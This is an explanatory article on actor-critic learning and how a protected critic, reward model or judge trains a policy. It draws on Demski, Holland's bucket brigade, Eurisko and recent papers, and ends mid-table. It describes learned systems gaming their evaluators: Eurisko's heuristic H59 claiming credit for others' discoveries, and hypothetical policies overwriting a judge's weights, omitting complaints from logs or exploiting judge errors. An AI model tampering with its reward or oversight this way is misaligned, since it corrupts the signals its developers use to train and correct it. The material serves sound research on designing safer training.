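# Two-Level Learning Systems in Which a Protected Module Trains the Policy

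## How a learner turns feedback into better behaviour

A two-level learning system is a machine-learning system with two parts. One learns to predict or evaluate, and the other, the policy, chooses what to do and improves by learning from the first part's output. Designers usually shield the evaluator from the policy, because a policy that could alter it could raise its own scores without getting better at the task. The design goes back at least to 1983, when Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used it in a program that learned to balance a pole. Developers now use a version of it to train the large language models behind chatbots.

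The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. For a person learning to bake bread in an unfamiliar oven, the policy is the whole set of baking habits, such as how much water to use, how long to let the dough rise and how hot to set the oven. One loaf is an episode, a stretch of activity with a definite end. The reward is the mark out of ten that the family gives the loaf. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) define the policy as a rule of behaviour, and the learner's goal as finding the rule with the highest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means on average, over good luck and bad.

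Suppose the baker knew that ten more degrees of heat would add half a mark and that an extra spoon of water would take off a quarter. A list of these effects, with one entry for every setting the baker can adjust, is called a gradient. It gives the direction in which to change all the settings at once and how steeply the mark would respond. A neural network has millions or billions of settings, called parameters, and training it consists largely of computing a gradient, taking a small step along it, and repeating.

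The baker doesn't get that list. The family gives a loaf a 4, and the cause could be the water, the rise, the heat or a stale bag of flour. Working out which decisions were responsible is called credit assignment, a problem that Pignatelli and colleagues trace to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They write that feedback tends to arrive late and with little information about its causes, so a learner struggles to tell a lucky result from a good decision. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) uses the term more broadly, for the whole process of turning feedback into improvements in a strategy. By that definition, a company deciding whom to promote also faces the problem.

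### Predicting and acting

Some of what the baker learns is much easier to learn. Before each loaf goes in, the baker guesses how long the crust will take to brown. Suppose the guess is 30 minutes and the crust takes 38. The guess was eight minutes too low, so the next one should be higher. The same loaf would have corrected any other guess, because the browning time doesn't depend on the prediction. Someone who had guessed 45 minutes would have learned that this was seven minutes too high.

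A baker sets the oven to 220 degrees and the loaf earns a score of 6. The score doesn't show what 240 degrees would have earned, or whether 6 is good for this flour. Feedback on an action covers only the action taken. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) explains that the error in supervised learning, where the right answer is known, shows how to change the output, while an evaluation alone does not. A learner that receives only an evaluation has to try alternatives and compare the results. Demski says that prediction gets its gradients "for free" while action does not, and calls this difference the gradient gap.

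A learner can still learn to act from raw rewards. Policy gradient methods make everything the learner did in an episode more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. This reinforces the bad decisions behind a good loaf along with the good ones, but over enough loaves the mistaken reinforcement cancels out and the useful reinforcement remains. Demski grants this, but notes that the estimates are much noisier and that, as far as he could tell, the learner has to meet the same kinds of situation again and again for the noise to average out.

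### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic learning reduces the noise by adding a predictor, called the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic is a learned estimate of future reward, written V(s), where s is the current state. For the baker, V(s) is a running guess at how the loaf will turn out, given how the dough looks now. If the guess rises after an action, that is evidence that the action helped, and the baker has it hours before anyone tastes the bread.

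One round goes like this:

1. The learner is in state s, and the critic supplies V(s).
2. The policy picks an action. The learner receives a reward r, possibly zero, and arrives in a new state s′.
3. The critic supplies V(s′), and the learner computes the temporal-difference error:

   δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

4. The learner uses δ to adjust the policy, and uses it again to adjust the critic.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. The first two terms of the formula are the revised estimate, made after seeing what the action led to, and V(s) is the earlier estimate. So δ measures how much better or worse things went than the critic had predicted.

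Say the dough has risen once and the critic puts its value at 4. The baker can bake it now or leave it in the fridge overnight, and leaves it. Nobody has eaten anything, so r = 0. In the morning the dough looks lively and the critic puts it at 6. With γ = 0.9,

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4.

The night in the fridge went better than expected, so the policy should choose it more often. The usual update, also given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), moves each parameter in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, by an amount proportional to the critic's estimate of how well the action did. Here that estimate is δ = 1.4. Suppose the policy holds one preference number for each option, converts the two into probabilities with the standard exponential formula (softmax), and starts at 50 percent each. With a step size of 0.5, the preference for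 waiting rises by 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.35, where the last factor is one minus the current probability. The preference for baking at once falls by the same amount. The chance of waiting next time rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

The critic also updates its estimate. The old estimate of 4 was 1.4 too low compared with its later estimate, so with a step size of 0.5 it rises to 4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 4.7.

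The critic and the policy both used the δ of 1.4, but for different purposes. The critic moved its estimate toward the revised value of 5.4, and it has finished learning when δ averages zero. The policy had no figure to match. Its update favours actions that produce a positive δ, the larger the better. Training the critic to make δ large as well would be a serious mistake. The critic could do this by raising V(s′) from 6 to 60 while the bread stayed the same, and the policy would then learn from a number unrelated to the bread.

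The critic corrects one guess with another that includes one piece of real data, the reward r. Barto concedes that this looks like the blind leading the blind, but says it is closer to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". He also considers tasks where reward comes only at the end, as in baking bread. On the first success, the only surprise comes at the tasting, and the critic raises its estimate for the moment just before. On the next success, that earlier moment produces a positive δ, and the surprise at the tasting shrinks. With each good loaf, the signal moves further back, until it reaches decisions made the day before. The critic thus assigns credit by converting a late reward into a series of early ones.

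This depends on the critic being roughly right. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states that if V is the true expected reward under the current policy, δ equals on average the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. If V is only approximate, δ inherits its error. In the baking example, if the lively-looking dough was really worth 4 and not 6, the correct δ was 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4, so the policy became more likely to choose the fridge when it should have become less likely to.

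### Scoring a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the scheme above. The model is the policy, the state is the user's prompt plus the text produced so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a complete response. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single score. Practitioners nearly always set γ to 1, so every token in the response then has the same return. If the score is used without adjustment, a decisive step in an argument gets the same credit as a pointless digression.

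For some tasks, an answer checker is enough to produce the score. The checker is an ordinary program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests, and returns pass or fail. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a checker needs a known answer or a precise specification, and usually gives no feedback on the steps in between.

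A reward model covers more ground. It is a model, usually itself built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made reward models standard from about 2022, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the reward model R to make the following quantity small, averaged over many pairs:

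−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the preferred response a 2 and the other a 1, the predicted chance that a person would choose the preferred response is σ(1), or about 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. As with the minutes in the oven, the observed choice gives the direction of the correction. Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole, which gives more precise credit to individual steps but, as Liu and colleagues note, requires costly step-by-step labels.

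A judge is a language model instructed to score outputs, often with no special training for the job. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for questions in medicine, law and finance. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a medical rubric might assign 5 points for advising a visit to a doctor, 3 for listing warning signs, and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that gives the advice, omits the warning signs and recommends the dose earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. If the judge overlooks the dose, the same response earns 5/8 = 0.625, and training will reinforce it according to that higher reward.

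It is unclear how much a judge's errors matter in practice. Plesner and colleagues trained small open-weight models under a range of judges and measured how often each judge agreed with three much stronger reference models. Judges with higher agreement did not reliably produce better policies. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on health questions after training under one judge and 0.46 after training under another whose agreement was lower. Agreement still mattered to some extent, since the smallest model finished well below its original score when trained under a very weak judge.

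The way the scores reach the policy may be part of the explanation. The first large systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method, with a critic alongside the reward model. The critic was typically another full-sized language model, which doubled the memory required. According to Yang and colleagues, most current training omits it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known replacement, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the update makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. Scores that are all too high by the same amount do no harm, because the average rises with them, but scores that are too high for only one kind of response distort the update.

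The critic has become optional for language models, although Yang and colleagues find that it still helps with long chains of reasoning. Training without a critic still uses another evaluator, the reward model or judge that supplies the score. Barto separated these two roles in 1995. In his diagram, a fixed critic assigns the primary reward, and an adaptive critic learns to predict it. For language models, the primary reward often comes from a learned model with errors of its own, and the policy trains against that model for thousands of steps.

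A single rule that learned straight from results would be simpler than a split learner, so the split needs a justification. One question is which failures it prevents, since a policy can raise its score not only by doing the task better but also by interfering with the evaluator or by finding outputs that an intact evaluator wrongly likes. Another is whether a learner can avoid the split, or whether anything that learns to act needs a predictor kept apart from its own goals. Demski disliked the two-level arrangement and called it impractical, but he saw no way around it. He labelled much of his reasoning as conjecture.

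## The argument that learning to act needs a separate predictor

Demski's argument for the split, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, has five steps:

1. To learn, a system needs an update, meaning a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
2. Prediction supplies one.
3. Action doesn't supply one, which leaves the gradient gap.
4. A learner that acts must therefore get its updates from something that already has them, namely a predictor.
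5. The designer must keep the predicting part away from the acting part's goals, because a corrupted predictor would teach the policy the wrong things.

The gap has two causes. The learner doesn't know which of its choices led to the mark, and it doesn't see what marks other choices would have earned. Removing one cause leaves the other. Even if the baker knew that the oven temperature alone accounted for a mark of 6, the baker couldn't tell from the mark whether to turn the oven up or down.

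A predictor helps with both. Demski's example is a company that gets a disappointing profit figure. Managers who understand the business can trace the figure to low sales and the low sales to a fault in the product, then fix the product. Or they might conclude that a recession was to blame and change nothing. Either way, they rely on a model of what would have happened otherwise, which the profit figure doesn't contain.

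The argument applies to online learning, where the learner acts in one continuing stream of events and can't rewind it. The problem is much easier for a designer who can rerun the whole task. She can run a fixed strategy from start to finish, record its total score, change the strategy and run the task again. Improving the strategy then means searching for a higher score.

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network, doesn't remove the difficulty, because it can work out how each parameter affected a score only when a formula connects the two. The baker's decisions affect the family's verdict through an oven, a bag of flour and several people's tastes, and nobody has a formula for those.

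### Corruption in two early programs

The argument requires a predictor that Demski calls "incorruptible". His evidence that corruption is a real danger comes from classifier systems, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. A classifier system is a program made of many small if-then rules that compete to act. Some rules only make a later success possible, and Holland needed a way to reward them too.

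Holland's answer was the bucket brigade. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes it as an economy in which every rule is a middleman. Each rule has a strength s. When a rule's conditions hold, it bids c × r × s for the right to act, where r measures how specific its conditions are and c is a small constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders act. Each one's strength falls by the amount of its bid, which is split equally among the rules whose messages triggered it. When the environment provides a payoff, the rules active at that moment divide it.

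Suppose a system has two rules for baking. "Chill" puts fresh dough in the fridge overnight and posts the message "dough ready". "Bake" needs both that message and dough that has actually risen, and it produces a loaf worth 50. Both rules start with a strength of 100, and every rule bids a tenth of its strength.

| Loaf | Chill pays | Bake pays Chill | Payoff to Bake | Chill's strength after | Bake's strength after |
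|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 50 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 50 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Eventually | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 |

Chill gains nothing from the first loaf. It profits from the second loaf on, because Bake has grown richer and bids more. Credit for the loaf has moved one step back along the chain without any rule storing a record of what happened earlier.

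The system could also contain a parasite called "Shout", which posts "dough ready" but never touches the dough. Holland considers a rule of this kind and argues that it loses strength until it can't compete. When Shout acts alone, the dough hasn't risen, so Bake stays idle and Shout loses its bid. Its strength falls from 100 to 90 to 81, and keeps falling. Holland mentions a "more interesting case", in which the useful rule and the parasite are active at the same time, but doesn't pursue it.

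Under his payment rule, Bake now splits its 50 between two suppliers, so Chill and Shout each collect 25 per loaf and settle at a strength of 250. The useless rule ends up as strong as the useful one, and it can also make the system choose worse. If a third rule, equally specific, skips the fridge and leads by a different chain to a loaf worth 30, that rule settles at 300 and bids 30. Chill can bid only 25, so the system stops making the better loaf.

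According to Demski, such parasites proved hard to get rid of, and he takes them as a warning against letting practical concerns influence the part of a system that assigns credit. Westerdale's later paper, *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference* (2024), suggests a different diagnosis. It treats a simplified bucket brigade as an actor-critic system whose critic keeps one number for each rule. The parasites, which Westerdale calls freeloaders, survive in this version even though the critic learns only from its own prediction errors.

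Freeloaders survive because the critic gives different situations the same value. Suppose Bake receives good dough half the time, making a loaf worth 50, and poor dough the other half, making a loaf worth 10. The critic has only one number for Bake, so it learns the average, 30. The rule that made the poor dough then gets 20 too much credit, and the rule that made the good dough gets 20 too little. If making poor dough saves 5 in effort, the policy will shift toward making it, and the average payoff will fall. Westerdale finds that freeloaders occur, with few exceptions, whenever a critic uses a temporal-difference method, and that they can steadily lower the average payoff.

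Keeping the predictor away from the policy's goals is therefore not enough to stop parasites. A critic whose only goal is accuracy can still reward the wrong rule if it can't tell good dough from poor. The remedy is a critic that makes finer distinctions.

Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, credits Stewart Wilson's system XCS with moving research on classifier systems toward judging rules by accuracy. Modern systems follow XCS in using a rule's accuracy, instead of its wealth, to guide the search for new rules. A rule that correctly predicts a bad loaf can then do as well as one that correctly predicts a good loaf, and a rule can no longer gain influence just by collecting payments. This fits Demski's view that learning to predict is the part to get right first.

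The second program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, failed more crudely. Lenat built it at Stanford from the late 1970s, and it searched for new ideas in fields such as circuit design and war games. Its working parts were heuristics, or rules of thumb, each with a number called its Worth. Some heuristics created or modified others, and Lenat deliberately did not distinguish these from heuristics about the subject being studied.

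AI researchers often tell the story of a Eurisko heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat confirms it in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program. One of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible Worth, 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly valued conjecture appeared.

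Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could change any safeguard Lenat added there. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't change. Another heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should delete them. That heuristic happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which solved the problem.

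H59 and Shout corrupted credit in different ways. H59 changed the records the program used to work out credit, while Shout profited from the payment system's rules without changing them. A barrier around those records would have stopped H59 but not Shout.

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, doubt that Lenat's barrier was a good solution even for Eurisko. They argue that a frozen level stops parasites only if it contains everything that assigns value, but then a large part of the program can't improve. Forbidding heuristics to reward themselves wouldn't be enough either. A heuristic could still gain by passing resources back to whichever judge rated it highly, which would give that judge more influence.

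Miller and Drexler propose a currency that heuristics can transfer but can't create. New money would come only from outside, in return for useful results, so a circle of heuristics that only reward one another would run out. This would have stopped H59, which created credit from nothing. It is much less clear that the currency would stop freeloaders, because the bucket brigade already passes on payments without creating any, and Westerdale's freeloaders still live on payoff that other rules produced. Miller and Drexler expect competition to weed out most such waste. The outside funder is also a kind of protected evaluator, although it judges only the final results and leaves the heuristics that judge intermediate steps free to evolve.

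### Learning to act without a critic

The danger of a corrupted predictor would matter less if a learner didn't need a predictor. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection with Demski soon after the essay appeared. He pointed to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which has no critic and uses a single update rule that runs at the end of each episode. Shah argued that a critic helps the learner learn from less experience but isn't essential.

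A small example shows how REINFORCE finds a direction. A policy chooses between recipe A, which earns 11, and recipe B, which earns 10. It has one adjustable number, a logit z, which it converts into the probability p of choosing A through the logistic function. At the start z = 0 and p = 0.5. After each loaf, REINFORCE changes z in proportion to

(reward − b) × (1 − p) if the policy chose A,

(reward − b) × (−p) if the policy chose B.

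Here b is a baseline, the reward predicted before the choice. Plain REINFORCE uses no prediction, so b = 0. The table gives the updates for three values of b.

| Baseline b | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no prediction) | +5.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |
| 10.5 (correct prediction) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 100 (absurd prediction) | −44.5 | +45.0 | +0.25 |

The average of +0.25 is exactly right, because the expected reward is 11p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + p, which rises at a rate of 0.25 per unit of z when p = 0.5. Without a prediction, the learner reinforces both recipes, but the better one slightly more.

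The baseline b drops out of the average. It contributes −b(1 − p) with probability p and +bp with probability 1 − p, so its expected contribution is −pb(1 − p) + (1 − p)bp, which is zero for any b.

The prediction reduces the noise. With b = 0, each update misses the average by 5.25, which is 21 times the size of the signal. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of trials, so the learner needs 21², or 441, loaves before the typical error in its average is as small as the signal. With b = 10.5, one loaf is enough. The noise seldom disappears completely. If the policy already chose A 80 percent of the time, a correct baseline of 10.8 would give updates of 0.04 and 0.64 around an average of 0.16, and in most real tasks the rewards also vary by chance.

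The absurd baseline in the last row makes learning much slower but doesn't push it in the wrong direction on average. A corrupted predictor used only as a baseline can therefore slow learning without teaching the policy to prefer the worse recipe. This holds only if the prediction doesn't depend on the policy's action.

The critic in an actor-critic system often does more than that, because its error signal, δ, includes V(s′), which depends on the action. Suppose the learner never sees the earnings and relies on a critic that correctly values A's loaf at 11 but overvalues B's at 13. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is +0.25 after A and −1.25 after B. The average is now −0.5, so the policy learns to prefer the worse recipe, and more practice strengthens that preference.

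Designers accept this risk because real results are noisy. Westerdale compares temporal-difference critics with trace methods, which credit earlier actions directly with the payoffs that follow. Trace methods are unbiased in principle, but they need a discount to control the noise, and the discount introduces distortions. Temporal-difference critics are biased but much less noisy. Westerdale writes that without such a reduction in noise, adaptation "would have to slow to a snail's pace".

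Demski at first rejected Shah's example, arguing that the episode boundaries REINFORCE normally relies on are a hidden model, because they build in the assumption that the rewards in an episode result from the actions in it. A creature acting in the world has no such boundaries, and REINFORCE would never update its policy if its single episode never ended.

Shah replied that the learner could work without the boundaries. Each time a reward arrived, it could reinforce all its earlier actions, giving less weight to older ones. Demski answered that this was still a fixed model, and a poor one, because it assumed that recent actions matter most.

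Demski then changed his mind and granted that REINFORCE was a plausible counterexample. If a punishment is unavoidable, the update will wrongly discourage whatever the learner did beforehand, but it will also discourage the alternatives when the learner tries those, so the errors should average out. In the last row of the table, for example, an unavoidable fine of 100 has exactly the same effect on the updates as a baseline of 100. Demski also now thought that the fading weights needn't be a claim about causes and could instead express how much the learner cares about distant rewards.

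Demski concedes a lot by accepting policy gradients. The claim that action gives no direction of improvement is false if the direction only has to be right on average, and the argument's first step requires little more than that. Prediction still makes learning faster, often by a very large factor, which is a good reason to use a predictor but doesn't show that a learner must have one.

### When the same situation never comes back

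Demski still worried about relying on ergodicity, the assumption that situations recur. He writes that real life might be ergodic in principle, but that the averages would take too long to settle for this to matter.

Demski looked for a learner that needed neither a predictor nor this assumption. One candidate, by Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber, tries every possible program as a policy, in longer and longer trials, and spends a growing share of its time on the best one found so far. Demski objects that this just makes the episodes longer, and that the learner still needs an environment where the effects of its earlier actions eventually fade.

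Demski thought more highly of an earlier design by Schmidhuber, in which the policy itself decides when to evaluate recent changes. At each evaluation, the system compares the average reward since a change with its lifetime average, and undoes the change if the recent average is lower. Demski likens this to a person who responds to a rough period by forgetting everything learned since it began.

This design needs no episodes or recurring states, but it fails when the reward falls steadily over time, whatever the agent does. Suppose the reward is 10 − t on day t, and on day 16 the agent discovers a habit that adds 3 a day. Its reward averages −5 over days 16 to 20, which is below its lifetime average of 0.25 on day 20, so it drops the habit. It will keep dropping good habits because the reward keeps falling.

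REINFORCE without a baseline fails here too. If the two recipes earn 11 − t and 10 − t, the average update at p = 0.5 is still +0.25, but the size of each individual update grows with t, too fast for averaging to reduce the error. The typical error in the average is about 2.5 after 100 loaves and about 29 after 10,000, so the learner becomes less able to tell which recipe is better as it gains experience.

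A very simple predictor fixes this by learning that reward falls by 1 each day and subtracting the expected amount. Every update is then +0.25 again. So in some environments, learning depends on having a prediction. This calculation, which isn't in Demski's essay, supports his side more strongly than a general complaint about noise does.

The example doesn't rescue the argument as a whole, because it relies on the daily fall being regular enough to predict. If nothing ever recurred in any form, a critic would have nothing to learn from either. Shah made a similar point when he doubted that anyone could prove much about actor-critic methods without episode boundaries. Demski's standard of comparison is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment and needs no ergodicity, but no real computer could run it.

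### Evolution as a learner without a predictor

Demski himself gives evolution as a counterexample, since it produces animals that act skilfully without any part that predicts how well a genome will do. His explanation is that evolution, like prediction, gets its gradient directly, because the number of offspring each genome leaves is the update. Many different genomes also live at the same time, so their results can be compared.

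One branch of classifier research took this route after the trouble with the bucket brigade. Researchers in the "Pittsburgh style" stopped assigning credit to individual rules and instead bred whole sets of rules, keeping the sets that performed best overall. A useless rule can still survive inside a good set, but it can't take credit from the other rules, because rules no longer pass credit to each other. However, these researchers gave up Holland's original aim of a system that learns while it acts, since each set needs its own trial.

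Westerdale shows that evolution and learning are closer than they look. In a broad class of learners, the frequency φ of any sequence of steps changes at the rate

φ′ = K × φ × υ,

where K is the learning rate and υ is the total value of the sequence, meaning the payoff before, during and after it, measured against the average. Strings of genes that reproduce in proportion to their value obey the same equation. For a learner with an imperfect critic, the equation still holds, but with false values in place of the true ones. Sequences that the critic overrates spread just as if they had earned it.

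So evolution differs from an actor-critic learner in acting on the offspring that actually appeared rather than on an estimate, not in its update rule. Using actual results doesn't fully protect against parasites, though, and Westerdale notes that biology has freeloaders too.

Demski doubts that engineers can copy evolution's method. In artificial evolution someone has to decide which candidates reproduce, as an animal breeder decides what to breed for, so the question of where the signal comes from returns. Shah asked why a good reward function couldn't select the candidates. Demski replied that a learner would need to try several actions at each step and get feedback on each, which requires a model outside a simulation.

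For language models, GRPO already works roughly as the first half of that reply describes, because a prompt is easier to repeat than a day in the world. It needs no critic, but it still needs scores, so Demski's question about the source of the signal remains.

Animals can't learn this way within a lifetime, because natural selection changes a population through births and deaths. Demski concludes that if learning to act does require a predictor, then evolved animals need one too, even though evolution did not. He says that much the same holds for markets and firms. A market improves when unprofitable firms fail, but to survive, a firm has to work out why it is losing money before it goes bankrupt.

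## What it means for the predictor or judge to be protected

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a human brain redesigned so that a single rule trains all of it. When something very bad happens, the rule uses backpropagation to adjust every synapse so that the bad thing becomes less likely in similar situations. A man called Ned tries out this brain on a camping trip. He wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The rule makes Ned less keen on camping, as intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

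Suppose, for example, that Ned's expected distress is the product of three probabilities: that he goes camping (0.5), that he opens his eyes at the sound (0.8) and that his visual system recognises the spider (0.9). The product is 0.36. Its derivatives with respect to the three probabilities are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, so a rule that reduces distress by gradient descent lowers all three. One step of size 0.1 takes them to 0.428, 0.755 and 0.86, and distress falls to 0.28. Ned's distress has fallen by 23 percent, but he goes camping only 14 percent less often. The rest of the reduction comes from his being less likely to open his eyes and to recognise the spider.

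Ned's visual system needs its own training signal. If a spider was there, "spider" was the right answer, so training for accuracy would raise its 0.9 for "spider", while the distress rule lowers it. Byrnes calls the distress rule's effect wishful thinking and cites Demski's split between policy and predictor as the way to avoid it.

Giving a predictor the right goal isn't enough to protect it from a policy, because the policy can still cut off its data. Training Ned's visual system for accuracy would save his eyesight, but he could still avoid distress by keeping his eyes shut, and his visual system would then have nothing to learn from.

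### Four kinds of protection

The word "protected" can refer to any of these properties:

- A module has a *separate objective* if its designers train it for accuracy and never for the policy's reward.
- It has *write protection* if neither the policy's updates nor the policy's actions can directly change its parameters or code.
- It has *input protection* if the policy's actions can't corrupt the data that the module learns from or reads.
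- It has *consequence-invariance* if training never selects it for the effects its outputs have on the world.

A policy can also change a module's parameters indirectly by influencing the module's training data, which this report counts as a failure of input protection. Each of the four properties can hold while the other three fail.

A predictor with a separate objective can still cause trouble. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommendation system whose only goal is to predict what users will click. It can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

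Krueger and colleagues built a small test for this. A learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess is 0 for both, but a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Guessing just above 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the second. Ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this, because each update depends only on the current error, which always falls as the guess moves towards 0.

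The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This could cause high failure rates, because it compares copies after their earlier guesses have taken effect. The goal remained accuracy throughout. On a simulated news site, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests sooner, faster and further.

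Suppose a real news site trained its click predictor like this, and the policy that picks the stories could edit the file holding the predictor's weights. The predictor's only protection would be its separate objective. The stories would change the users it learns from, selection among copies of the predictor would reward it for its effects, and the policy could overwrite its weights.

The training code determines whether the policy's updates can change the module. A stop-gradient is an instruction that passes a number forward unchanged but sets its gradient to zero. Applying one to the critic's values prevents the policy's update from raising δ simply by inflating V(s′). Freezing the module's weights blocks every update, including those that would make the module more accurate. Neither method stops the policy from changing the module through its actions, so if the policy can run programs,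 the designer must also restrict its access to the module's files.

Freezing a judge's weights doesn't guarantee that it judges well. Suppose a company trains several judges for its sales chatbot, rewarding each judge for the sales made by an earlier chatbot that it trained. The company freezes the judge whose chatbot sold the most and uses it to train a new chatbot. The judge scores a log of each conversation, which the new chatbot writes. The new chatbot can't change the judge's weights, but it can leave complaints out of the log. The company also trained the judge for the chatbot's own goal, sales, and selected it for its effect on sales.

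A predictor's inputs can be protected even when its goal and weights are not. For example, a program that trades electricity might use one network to forecast the weather from satellite readings and another to trade on the forecasts. The forecasts are also public, so they move prices. No trade can change the weather or the readings, so the inputs are protected. But the designer trains both networks together for profit, so the forecaster's goal becomes profit, and every update that improves the trading also changes its weights. If a false storm warning would move prices in a profitable direction, training will favour issuing one.

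*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest account of consequence-invariance. It requires that the training objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep never reward or penalise a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training can penalise it for giving a flood the wrong probability, but not because deploying its answer led to the flood.

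They also state the requirement as a symmetry. Let J(Q) be the training objective's value for a predictor Q, and let σ be a relabelling that swaps futures that were equally likely beforehand and leaves the past unchanged. The objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether mill A or mill B supplies a bakery. If an objective measures only accuracy, its value stays the same when A and B are swapped in both the forecasts and the outcomes, but adding a bonus whenever A wins would make the value change under that swap.

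Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that gives the same answer to every question passes this test, so consequence-invariance doesn't imply accuracy. Consequence-invariance can also hold without the other protections. Suppose a network with random, untrained weights scores photographs of loaves. The policy supplies the photographs and can retouch them, and it sometimes accidentally overwrites the network's weights when saving its own files in the same folder. The network is still consequence-invariant because nothing has selected it for its effects.

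That last condition, consequence-invariance, is hard to maintain without write protection. If the policy learned to overwrite the judge's weights because doing so raised its scores, the policy's training would in effect be selecting the judge for its consequences.

A predictor's outputs can still affect the world even when training doesn't select for those effects. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and the forecast frightens depositors, so the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that matches the true chance is p = 0.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0 makes the true chance 0.2 and has an error of 0.2, and a forecast of 1 has the same error. A forecaster trained to minimize this error, taking its own influence into account, would therefore publish 0 or 1, although neither matches the true chance.

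Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023), analyse a remedy that puts a stop-gradient on the true chance. Each update then holds that chance fixed and moves the forecast towards it, so in the bank example the forecast settles at 0.5. This forecast is honest, but the bank fails half the time, compared with a fifth of the time after a forecast of 0. Where several forecasts would come true, the starting point and the details of the search determine which one the forecaster reaches. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that an outer search over training methods can bypass the stop-gradient, as population-based training did in the earlier experiments.

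### Why a protected module can still be wrong

None of these protections makes a module accurate on outputs it has never seen. Suppose a judge learns from 10,000 loaves, and every good loaf among them has a dark crust. The rules "well baked" and "dark" fit those loaves equally well. The policy then tries brushing pale dough with molasses. If the judge has learned "dark", it gives the loaf a 9, while the family gives it a 3. The judge's score is wrong even if the designers trained it only for accuracy, froze it, sealed its camera and ignored its effects when choosing it. A policy can exploit the error without interfering with anything.

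Byrnes discusses the same ambiguity in *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026. A history of punishments for lying fits both the rule that lying is bad and the rule that getting caught lying is bad. He argues that a learned value function is most prone to error on new ideas, where it has to piece together a value from old cases that only partly match, and a capable policy produces new ideas all the time.

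Bengio and colleagues' safety argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their accuracy results also allow a trained predictor to be overconfident on rare questions. These limits matter much more when the predictor is a judge than when it answers ordinary questions, because training pushes the policy toward outputs that score highly, which can make a rare error common.

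Greater accuracy can cause a different problem. Byrnes points out that a value function that predicted reward perfectly would give a very high value to a plan for hacking the reward system, because the plan would produce a lot of reward. A critic with a separate objective can therefore still assign a high value to the interference that write protection is supposed to prevent.

### Protection in real systems

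The table applies the four definitions to common designs.

| System | Separate objective | Write protection | Input protection | Consequence-invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | Yes | Yes, if it shares no parameters with the policy | No | Yes, under plain gradient training |
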